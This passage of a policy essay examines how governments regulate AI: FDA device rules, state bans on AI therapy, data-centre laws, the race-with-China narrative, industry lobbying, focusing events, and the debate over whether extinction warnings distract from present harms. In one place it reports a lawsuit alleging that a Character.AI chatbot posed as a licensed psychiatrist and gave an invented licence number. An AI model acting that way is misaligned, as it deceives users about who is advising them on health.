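Lawyers disagree about how much this changed. Gonzalez and Newberger see a push towards deregulation and ask whether the agency has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) denies that it was a fundamental shift, because most of the old policies remain, including review of software for time-critical decisions. The rule on images also remains, and it matters most to the argument that flagship sectors attract regulation. Software that reads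 a mammogram still counts as a device, and radiology makes up about three quarters of the list, so the best-known showcase is still regulated while products around it no longer are.

Generative AI is now drawing the FDA's attention. In August the agency published a discussion paper on devices that use it, acknowledging "unique risks" alongside "transformative promise" (FDA, 2026). *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and companies had sent in hundreds of comments by November. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) says the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI and finalise its guidance on AI devices generally by the autumn of 2027. A company called UpDoc had already announced FDA clearance in June for a language model that talks to patients and adjusts their medication within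 limits set by a clinician, according to Manatt's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). Mesko wrote in September that no such device had authorisation, perhaps because the public list lags behind the agency's decisions.

This record supports the claim that flagship applications attract regulators' attention early, but it gives less support to the idea that this attention leads to stricter rules. The FDA presented its August paper as part of the Trump administration's effort to speed medical products to market. That puts the agency in a position somewhat like that of the old Atomic Energy Commission, which had to both promote and regulate a technology.

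### State laws on therapy and schools

State legislatures have been stricter, above all on mental health. In August 2025, Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (Illinois General Assembly, *Public Act 104-0054*), which allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, but must get written consent before using it on a recorded or transcribed session. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, converse with clients as a therapist would, detect emotions, or write treatment plans that no professional has reviewed. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

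The politics of the Illinois law closely fit the sector-attraction argument. The bill passed almost unanimously, partly in response to news stories about chatbots that had given clients harmful advice (Silverboard and Santana, *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy*, 2025). Therapists were also an organised profession whose jobs were at stake. The state licensing department's announcement, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (IDFPR, 2025), presented the law as protection for those jobs as well as for patients. Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont followed in 2026, and the bans rest largely on the states' existing power to license mental health professionals (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026).

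Some states did not need a new law to act against AI companies. Pennsylvania sued the maker of Character.AI in May 2026 under its Medical Practice Act, after one of the company's chatbots allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave an invented licence number. Manatt points out that the state does not have to prove that any patient was harmed to get the order it is seeking. No court has yet found against the company. Texas has also relied on older law, according to Quartz (2026). Attorneys general have no equivalent of a medical practice act to use against frontier risk.

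The pattern in schools is similar but weaker. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) lists new laws on generative AI in education in Idaho, classroom technology in Utah, and AI use and safety in instruction in Virginia. The EU similarly includes exam marking in its list of high-risk uses.

The difficulty is that governments rarely promote AI therapists or AI that helps insurers refuse claims, yet Manatt counts six states that legislated on insurers' use of AI in 2026. These laws show that health attracts rules whether or not the particular use is a showcase. Companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, have attracted rules even though they belong to no regulated sector. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 14 states that passed laws on them in the first half of the year, often with provisions on self-harm and on sexual content involving minors.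 The harm to victims, many of them children, seems to have been enough to prompt these laws. The argument is therefore stronger if it drops the word "flagship" and says that rules follow identifiable victims and existing institutions, which showcases often have.

### How a showcase wins exemptions

Attention from lawmakers can also lead to lighter regulation. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and replaced it with a much narrower one in May 2026, before the original had taken effect. The new law largely exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, except when they use automated systems to make decisions about employment or eligibility for financial assistance. It also exempts FDA-regulated medical devices. Supporters of the sector-attraction argument would answer that these exemptions avoid duplication. That is convincing for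 devices but less so for hospitals, because HIPAA mainly governs how they handle patients' data and has little bearing on whether an algorithm treats patients fairly.

Utah went further and suspended a rule to make room for a showcase AI project. Under a state programme that gives AI companies temporary relief from certain legal requirements, it signed an agreement with the company Doctronic in January 2026 to let AI renew prescriptions. In April, the state's medical licensing board, which said nobody had consulted it, asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. State officials refused the next day, noting that a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it went to a pharmacy, and promised to consult the board on future health agreements. If flagship sectors attract regulation, a body like this board should bring rules to AI, but its prompt objection has so far failed to stop the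 pilot.

The federal government has proposed a smaller exemption, which would drop the requirement that certified health-records software carry "model cards" describing its AI tools. Manatt reported in the summer that the rule was still not final. These cases don't establish that flagship status caused the leniency, since Colorado was also facing a lawsuit from the AI company xAI and pressure from Washington. But they do show that prominence does not always bring more regulation.

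### Climate, a showcase with few rules

Governments promote AI for the climate about as warmly as AI for health. The EU has formally joined its digital and environmental policies in a "twin transition", expecting each to help the other. In *(Re)framing Sustainability in National AI Strategies*, Maas (2026) examined seven strategy documents from Austria, France and Ireland and found that they avoid AI's environmental harms wherever possible and present AI as a way to save energy and adapt to climate change. When the documents do mention the harms, they tend to cover only electricity use and carbon emissions, leaving out matters such as mining and water, and to rely on future technology for a solution. Because this is a close reading of three countries' texts, it is better evidence of what governments say than of why they legislate as they do.

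The official claims have some basis. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that existing applications, if widely adopted, could cut energy-related emissions by about 5% in 2035, more than data centres would emit. It also warned that nothing currently ensures such adoption. The electricity use is more certain because it can be metered, whereas the benefit has to be estimated by comparison with a world in which nobody used AI to manage the grid. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's account of the agency's figures, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). In November 2026 the IEA projected a rise to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).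 AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase.

Few rules cover climate applications themselves, and the sector-attraction argument can explain why. A flawed climate model doesn't injure a patient, and no board licenses climate modellers. If promotion alone attracted rules, climate applications should have more of them. Data centres have neighbours and share a grid with households, and US states already have commissions that regulate electricity companies. Brennen counts 28 state data-centre laws by July 2026. Oklahoma requires electricity companies to recover from very large customers the costs of serving them, and Alabama gave its utility commission a process for reviewing large contracts. The lawmakers were mostly protecting household bills and local water, not checking promises about the climate.

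Disclosure rules also focus on buildings. The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with more than 500 kilowatts of computing power to report their energy performance, and several US states added audit or disclosure requirements in 2026. The EU's AI law, as adopted in 2024, also requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much energy a model consumes for regulators, but not for the public. None of these rules requires a government to show that a climate application it advertises saves more energy than it uses.

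### Two explanations for the same gap

Both the sector-attraction argument and the crowding-out argument predict a country with many rules on hospitals and schools and few on frontier models. They differ over what the country would have looked like without its flagship campaign. In this invented example, crowding out is complete, so that every rule a regulator writes on one subject costs it a rule on the other:

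| | Hospital and school rules | Frontier rules |
|---|---|---|
| Actual country, after the campaign | 60 | 4 |
| Without the campaign, if crowding out is right | 52 | 12 |
| Without the campaign, if sector attraction is right | 20 | 4 |

Researchers can observe only the top row. Which of the other two is right matters for policy, because a government that wanted more frontier rules could get them by toning down its campaign in one case, but would have to create an institution responsible for frontier models in the other. A gap could also open without either mechanism. *Moving beyond competition* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding) recommends that countries begin cooperating on AI in areas such as health, education and environmental monitoring, because frameworks already exist there and security concerns are small. Governments that took this advice would regulate the easy subjects first, even though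 they knew about the hard ones.

Comparing American states is a rough way to tell the explanations apart. California and New York both passed companion-chatbot laws and frontier-model laws in 2025. Illinois, which has the strictest therapy law, followed with a frontier law that Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists as enacted by early August 2026. This is weak evidence against crowding out, the idea that rules on everyday harms use up a legislature's attention and so slow its action on frontier models. All three are large, Democratic-controlled states with more capacity to legislate than most, and most of the states that passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026 have no comparable frontier law.

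## The case that rivalry, industry pressure and incidents matter more than showcases

According to the crowding-out argument, what a government says about AI in hospitals affects which dangers it regulates. A competing account holds that such talk is mostly presentation. Ministers mention tumours because voters like to hear about them, but the rules depend on fear of another country, pressure from companies and past incidents. If a government stopped promoting AI cancer screening, it would still face the same rivals, lobbyists and incidents, and on this account it would end up with much the same rules.

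Rivalry, industry pressure and incidents should lead to different kinds of rules. Rivalry should discourage rules that slow a country's own AI developers and encourage rules that keep technology from foreigners. Industry pressure should shift obligations from the firms that build models to the hospitals and schools that use them. Incidents should produce rules on whatever has recently caused well-publicized harm to people. But any of the three could result in few rules on frontier risk, so finding few such rules doesn't by itself favor this account over the crowding-out argument.

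### What the race narrative makes expensive

The race narrative makes delay the main objection to a rule. Suppose a country thinks its best models are six months ahead of its rival's, and a bill would add two months of safety testing before each release. Someone preoccupied with the race would see the bill as giving up a third of the lead to protect against a disaster that may never happen. The same person would see a limit on chip exports as a gain because it slows the rival, even though domestic chip makers lose some sales.

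Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. His examples include Vice President Vance's warning at the 2025 Paris summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, and OpenAI's warning to the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". That year the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China, but the measure did not become law.

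Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if a lead lasts, regulation slows developers substantially, and going faster makes the country safer on balance. He rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Someone who believes in the race could reply that a shrinking lead is a reason to hurry. The dispute matters for judging the policy, but politicians can act on the race narrative whether or not it is sound.

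The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, finds that industry and national security figures use the race narrative to resist antitrust and privacy rules, not only frontier rules. Privacy rules mostly address application risk, so rivalry alone can't explain why application risk would get more rules than frontier risk. The explanation must also assume that rules on models slow the companies in the race, whereas rules on uses such as hospital AI slow the users instead.

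Rivalry can also lead to frontier rules. The Internet Governance Project (2026) argues that the race narrative ties AI to national security, which gives officials a reason to keep foreign companies out and even to require licences for domestic models. In June 2026, an administration that had promised to protect American leadership in AI issued an executive order asking companies to submit frontier models for assessment before release. Because rivalry can explain both resistance to rules and their adoption, the theory is harder to refute. Its most useful prediction is that governments will limit a rival's access first and adopt rules against losing control of their own models later, if at all.

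If showcases are only presentation, the race narrative might be too. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that it is an "open secret in DC" that anything with the word China attached gets done. People might invoke China to win support for policies they want for other reasons. The best evidence that officials believed the race narrative is what they said in private. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a news column whose writers recalled that President Biden's senior officials came back to China in every background conversation. The officials worried about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but they weighed every risk against the chance that China would get ahead. This is a journalists' summary of one administration, but it is hard to explain as public relations.

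Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, doubts that the race existed when Washington began to talk about it. In a passage in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), he concludes that the story of a race to superintelligence was built and promoted almost entirely by "US-associated actors". The rivalry isn't wholly an American invention, since China's AI plan refers to national competitiveness and "comprehensive national power", according to a Lowy Institute article. But wanting to be strong in AI is different from racing to build superintelligence, and the race is what makes a few months of testing look like too long a delay.

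Voters don't appear to be demanding that sacrifice. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 survey in which most American voters, when forced to choose, preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Respondents faced no consequences for their answers, and a real loss to China might change their minds. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* also shows that Americans care whether the US leads. Still, if rivalry weakens frontier rules, it probably does so more through officials and companies than through public opinion.

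In an experiment reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people in seven countries evaluated proposals for AI regulation that varied in features such as the area in which AI would be used. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation whatever the area, although the result for China fell just short of statistical significance. If beneficial uses made people less worried about AI in general, one might expect at least some areas to produce the opposite preference. But the experiment only named the areas, which is a much weaker treatment than a minister's speech about the lives AI will save there.

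### How people talk about AI

Daniel Stone, a researcher at Cambridge, has studied individual metaphors in the race narrative. In *International AI Narratives Research* (2024), he analysed about 300,000 words from the EU, Britain and the United States. Much of the sample came from committee hearings involving legislators, officials, companies, academics and campaigners. He also included speeches by political leaders and public social media comments responding to the proceedings.

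In *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026) sorted 685 metaphors from MetaNet, a linguistic database, and compared the result with 82 earlier studies. This produced 22 main frames, or families of metaphors that share a logic, with narrower frames inside them. For example, one speaker told the European Parliament that AI progress was a stream that surges forward and erodes boundaries, so society should prepare as it would for a flood. Stone observes that in this account nobody caused the flood, so nobody can be held responsible.

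Four frames dominate the sample:

| Frame | Who relies on it | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Journey-Race | Industry, very consistently | There is a prize worth winning and the race has begun |
| Journey | Civil servants | Progress is under way, towards an unstated destination |
| War | Campaigners, academics and many politicians | Something precious is under threat from an enemy |
| Building | Political leaders, among others | People with different skills should plan together and lay foundations |

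The race metaphor leaves room for rules, but only ones like those in athletics, which stop runners from cheating and make the winner legitimate without addressing whether anyone should run. Stone's example is Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who told a Senate committee that as companies race to be first, "testing and auditing should happen at regular checkpoints". Amodei was asking for regulation, so the metaphor doesn't always serve deregulation.

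Stone also argues that campaigners help industry by accident. War talk needs an enemy, and campaigners variously name Mark Zuckerberg, technology companies or AI itself. Most people distrust the companies but don't think them evil enough to justify a war. The public therefore settles on a foreign power as the enemy, and industry's offer of a national champion starts to look sensible. Stone infers this from patterns in speech and did not test whether war talk makes people more supportive of industry.

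Experiments on metaphor do not help much. Stone cites a Stanford study in which people who read about crime as a beast favoured more policing, while those who read about it as a virus favoured social reform. When Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated a version of the experiment in 2014, they found no effect of the metaphor.

The coding is also only moderately reliable. The method's website, also called *Narrative Frames*, reports 862 coded passages in 248,293 words, somewhat fewer than Stone's round figure. Agreement between coders on the main frames was 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Klaus Krippendorff suggested 0.667 as the lowest value for even tentative conclusions. The broad contrast between industry's single frame and the campaigners' many probably holds, because coding errors would tend to make it look smaller.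 More important here, we can't compare the race narrative with flagship narratives by counting metaphors, because a promise such as "AI will find tumours earlier" may contain no metaphor at all.

In *How national narratives drive AI policy* (*MIT Science Policy Review*, 2026), Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues compare the national narratives of the United States, China and the EU, meaning collective stories, rooted in a country's history, about who its people are and what part government should play in technology. They argue that these stories shape how each power sees AI's benefits and harms, and that policies differ for this reason as well as because of economic interests and technical disagreements. In case studies of pairs of powers, they trace bilateral tensions to competing narratives and argue that these obstruct wider cooperation. As a remedy, they suggest cooperation in narrow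 technical areas where the powers need the same thing.

If national narratives shape AI rules, differences in outlook matter more than the applications a minister advertises. Health care is a common promise, so it can't explain much of why one power's rules differ from another's. But narratives rooted in history change slowly, and American policy on AI safety changed abruptly in January 2025 when a new president took office. A national narrative may explain why Washington, Beijing and Brussels start from different places, but it can't easily explain why one of them changes course within a year.

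### Companies and the rules they prefer

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines industry influence through 17 interviews with AI policy experts, conducted in early 2024. Most of the experts were American, and none then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The paper defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that both results from industry influence and harms the public interest.

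Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other channel of influence. Advocacy, such as private meetings and salon dinners, came up in 13, and influence through academic research in 10. Only four interviewees named donations and gifts as an important channel at the time. Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, while only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, the main danger in the classic theory of capture.

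One of Wei and colleagues' findings offers a direct alternative to the crowding-out argument. Interviewees said that companies had pushed for rules on individual uses of AI instead of rules on general-purpose models, and that some companies wanted the businesses that deploy a model, not its developer, to bear the obligations. If those efforts succeeded, a country would have many rules for hospitals and few for model developers, for reasons unrelated to its flagship campaign. Wei and colleagues show that companies sought this outcome but not that they caused it, and most of their interviewees did not think that US policy had been captured.

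Lobbying spending has since grown. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

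These sums show how much companies care about policy but little about which risks they want governments to ignore. American lobbying disclosures list topics but don't divide a company's total among them, so Meta's figure covers everything from AI to child safety. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, on topics that included AI safety standards, export controls and cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Spending may also be a response to policy. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* links a surge in the third quarter to bipartisan criticism and the prospect of more regulation.

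Election money is similarly ambiguous. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million given by AI companies and their leaders to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. That total includes money from donors with opposing aims. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have funded a group that favours light regulation, whereas Anthropic gave $20 million to one that supports safeguards.

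The arguments companies make in public are easier to study. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) coded 100 news articles for methods of influence and the narratives used to justify them. Of these, 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of the first three AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI law. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16% of the articles and complaints about red tape in 15%, followed by appeals to the national interest, including the AI race. The argument that regulation would block "potentially life-saving innovations" also appeared, but only within an infrequent group of narratives about freedoms and rights.

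This supports the view that health promises play little part in arguments against regulation. The coding calls for some caution because the two people who read each article initially identified exactly the same methods in only 21 of the 100 articles, and none in common in 35, before resolving their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues state that their results don't establish any effect on regulation. A newspaper covering a dispute over a bill may also quote the complaint about red tape but leave out the hospital visit where a minister agreed to oppose the bill.

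Businesses do not appear to overwhelm officials with expertise in formal consultations. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 US federal consultations about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues find little support for the claim that public comments alone allow companies to capture regulators. However, they included only consultations that led to a government response, so a proposal that companies had killed early would not appear. Their data also exclude anything said at the salon dinners.

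Companies can use both reassurances and warnings about AI to influence regulation. Wei and colleagues describe companies choosing favourable examples of AI use to suggest that regulation is unnecessary. Warnings about frontier models can also be useful to companies. Some interviewees worried that voluntary safety policies, such as the one Anthropic published in 2023, would set the terms for later law, and one thought that large companies might want their existing practices written into rules so that competitors had to match them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more broadly that hasty rules inspired by fear of AI invite capture by dominant firms, because officials who lack expertise must get it from those firms.

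A warning can be true even when the company giving it stands to benefit, but the company's interest makes it harder to infer influence from what it says. If a company praises medical AI when it opposes a bill and warns of catastrophe when it supports one, its position on the bill may explain its message, rather than the message explaining its position.

### When an incident changes the law

A focusing event can advance an issue despite both rivalry and lobbying. John Kingdon introduced the term, but defined it loosely enough to include a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist, narrowed the definition in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a paper Birkland co-wrote, sets out his definition. A potential focusing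 event is sudden and fairly rare. It causes harm, or reveals the possibility of harm, to a particular area or community, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same moment.

The timing takes away an advantage that established interests usually have. According to a course summary from MIT OpenCourseWare, Birkland gives three reasons why events help those who want change. More attention to an issue brings more criticism of existing policy, a sudden event gives the groups in charge less time to present it favourably, and campaigners find it easier to recruit members and organise protests.

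The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had argued for more than a decade about oil-spill liability, including whether federal law should override stricter state laws. The spill broke the deadlock, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. The years of argument had already produced proposals that Congress could adopt quickly.

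School shootings in the United States are just as sudden and far more painful, yet they seldom change the law. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on a bitterly contested issue, both sides respond to an event by flooding the debate with their own account of the problem and its solution. They list several conditions that make an event more powerful:

- the event surprises people, and officials can plausibly say that nobody could have foreseen it;
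- the harm is severe or widespread;
- advocates succeed in defining the problem in a way that points to a particular solution;
- the agencies and laws already in place allow someone to act.

Research by Kristin O'Donovan suggests that one event is seldom enough to bring change, which usually follows an accumulation of experience. The opportunity lasts only about as long as the public and media pay attention to the disaster and the recovery. Even a law passed in that time may only send more money to existing programmes.

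The theory predicts that AI regulation will be uneven even without flagship narratives. The lowering of exam grades in England in 2020 met most of the conditions, because it was sudden, affected an identifiable group and became known to everyone on the same day. Voice-cloning fraud harms many people who learn of it separately, so the harm becomes visible more gradually, as statistics accumulate. DeLeo and colleagues found that even Covid-19, which dominated Congress and the press, did not fit the classic definition, partly because it developed over time. An outbreak of an AI-designed pathogen might not fit it either, because diseases usually take weeks or months to spread. But DeLeo and colleagues note that fast-moving epidemics, such as Ebola in 2014, can reach the government's agenda in much the same way as a sudden disaster.

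Birkland's definition includes events that merely reveal a possible harm, so a demonstration of what a model can do might create an opportunity to regulate before anyone is hurt. ChatGPT, released while the EU was negotiating its AI law, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which preceded the US order of June 2026, may have done this. If they did, governments don't need a catastrophe before they act on frontier risk. But a launch also promotes the technology, and the same event may persuade one official to regulate and another to invest.

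It is easy to call something a focusing event after a law has passed. Birkland writes of "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will command. A test of the theory would have to list AI incidents by severity and suddenness, without regard to what followed, and then count the laws introduced after them and in comparable quiet periods. Picking famous incidents that preceded famous laws would show an effect even if there was none. A fair test would include incidents that no legislature acted on, as well as apparent support for the theory such as the state laws on companion chatbots that followed reports of harm to children.

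### A cure as a reason to win

The best reply to this case is that showcases may strengthen the other explanations. Stone's race frame needs a prize that everyone agrees is good, and for most voters being first to a cure for cancer is a much better prize than being first to a general-purpose model. A government could then argue that a safety test would delay treatments for patients as well as help China. The flagship narrative might therefore have a large effect when combined with rivalry, even if it has none on its own.

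The experiment proposed earlier, in which people read about AI cancer screening, rivalry with China or neither, could separate the possibilities if a fourth group read about both. Everyone would then say whether they supported compulsory safety tests before the release of a frontier model. These invented percentages show what different theories predict, assuming that 60% support testing after the neutral text:

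| Theory | Cancer care only | Rivalry only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showcases are only presentation | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Showcases have a separate effect | 55 | 50 | 45 |
| Showcases give the race a prize | 60 | 50 | 38 |

In the last row, the cancer text has no effect by itself but lowers support by a further 12 points among people who have also read about China. Statisticians call this an interaction and calculate it by subtracting the cancer text's effect without the rivalry text from its effect with it: (38 − 50) − (60 − 60) = −12. For the other two theories the result is zero. A study with only the first three groups couldn't distinguish the first theory from the last. A study that included the fourth group would also need to be large, since detecting an interaction takes about four times as many participants as detecting an average effect of the same size.

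Evidence about real governments is harder to get. Countries that advertise AI in health care but have no frontier AI companies are a useful test, because they have less reason to think they could win the race. If they neglect misuse risk as much as the United States or China does, rivalry can't be the main cause. Their frontier rules would be a poor guide to whether they do, since they have few frontier developers to regulate.

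A sudden change in rivalry would also be a useful test, if flagship campaigns stayed the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and its performance alarmed American politicians who had thought their country was comfortably ahead. A fall in support for frontier rules straight afterwards would point to rivalry as the cause. But President Trump returned to office on the day of the release, so in Washington the effects of the two events are almost impossible to separate. State legislatures offer a better test, because many of them had the same party in charge before and after.

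## The opposite case, that frontier warnings crowd out everyday harms

People who blame showcases, rivalry or lobbying for the lack of frontier rules assume that frontier risk gets too little attention, but other critics think it gets too much. These critics argue that talk of catastrophe, rather than talk of cures, distorts regulation at the expense of people whom AI already harms through biased decisions, surveillance and poor working conditions. This is usually called the distraction argument.

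### Critics of promises and warnings alike

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter, signed by more than 2,000 people, calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Three days later Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who had written a well-known 2021 critique of large language models, replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that the signatories ignored harms already under way, including exploited workers, mass data theft and the concentration of power in a few hands. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said that the letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now" (AI Now Institute,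 *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*).

These critics also object to flagship narratives. Gebru and colleagues thought it dangerous to "distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of DAIR and the linguist Emily Bender scorn the idea that text generators could make up for shortages of teachers or affordable health care, and accuse corporate laboratories of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* traces both the promises and the warnings to a belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined system that would match people across most tasks. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, for example, dismissed the climate costs of data centres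 because he thought AGI had the best chance of solving climate change. On this account, a government that switched from advertising cures to warning of extinction would still be telling the public that AI is about to become all-powerful.

The AI Now Institute argues that frontier warnings encourage the idea of an arms race with China, which in turn encourages export controls. It also argues that the warnings reduce public debate to whether AI should speed up or slow down, leaving little room to discuss AI's other effects on society.

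Politicians also argue that warnings of extinction distract from other harms, though not always with the same harms in mind. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The near-term risks were cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation, which are misuse risks, whereas bias and working conditions are mostly application risks.

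### Whether the warnings suit large companies

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the boldest claim about motive. He argues that AI companies point to harms that have not happened yet, which makes present harms look small and the companies look like the only people able to control their creations. He contrasts this with tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, and with the industries that copied them. He notes that the executives who signed the 2023 letter did not pause. He also relies on the order of events in the EU, where Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning about extinction and praised voluntary American rules in September 2023, during negotiations over the EU's AI law, then pushed to weaken much of the law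 a few months later.

The sequence fits his account, but ChatGPT came before all of it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted interest and investment, and faster development then made more people worry about where it would lead. To establish the distraction argument, a critic would have to show that the warnings caused the investment or the prominence of technology executives, and that these drew effort away from present harms. The paper concedes that executives who resist regulation while proposing to regulate themselves could well draw effort away in this way, and that very abstract warnings about systems that do not exist could distract if they play down current harms.

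Companies normally play down the dangers of their products, so a company's warning would usually be evidence of sincerity. Critics have to explain why AI companies' warnings are different, and their best explanation is that these warnings have often led to promises instead of laws. Hanna and Bender cite the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they call toothless. The explanation is weaker for binding rules, because AI companies and their leaders back political groups on opposite sides of that issue. The spending trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would also exempt small competitors, so it would be a poor way for large companies to keep them out.

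The critics do not object to rules on developers either. Gebru and colleagues want the law to make companies document and disclose their training data and model architectures, which is a model-based rule. A legislator could include both that rule and a frontier testing requirement in the same bill.

RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of the AI researchers surveyed named existential risk as their greatest worry, and that it was not among the top ten concerns. This gives the critics some support, since it weakens the claim that experts as a group put extinction first. But a researcher who thinks disaster has a one-in-twenty chance may still worry more about disinformation, and would presumably want the government to address both.

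### Three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three manifestos and treat critics of extinction talk as another group with its own narrative. *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents people who fear extinction. MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) represents those who want faster development. In it, the investor Marc Andreessen says that more technology can solve any material problem. DAIR's research philosophy (2022) represents the critics of present injustice, and calls for research shaped by marginalised communities and a right to refuse to build harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare the texts on their vision of the future, their view of the social order, the role they give to science, and their position on how far people can still change course.

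They conclude that MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR all give deterministic accounts of AI's future. MIRI regards catastrophe as almost certain unless governments create an "off switch". Andreessen thinks prosperity will follow if governments leave markets alone. DAIR expects AI to entrench existing inequalities unless communities reorganise research. Each therefore presents its own remedy as the only way to avoid a bad future.

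A single text can show that a position exists and how its parts fit together, but not how common it is in its camp. MIRI is among the more pessimistic organisations that warn about AI, and an AI company's safety policy would probably have made that camp look much less fatalistic. The texts also have different purposes. DAIR was describing how it does research, so it had little reason to discuss rules for frontier models. The finding that all three are deterministic may partly result from choosing manifestos, since people rarely write one to say that things could go several ways.

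Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers. Their brief survey of governments gives the distraction argument mixed support. They say critical scholarship informed the EU's AI law, and that Britain's AI Security Institute studies bias as well as catastrophic risks. The critics' best example is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which used a training threshold of 10^26 operations. Oldenburg and Papyshev think this treated governance as technical containment and sidelined economic and labour harms. But the order also addressed discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses.

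### What people thought after reading about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument's psychological claim with three online experiments. In 2024 they recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, for a total of 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice.

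Each experiment had four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate harms and one on its benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone or political slant.

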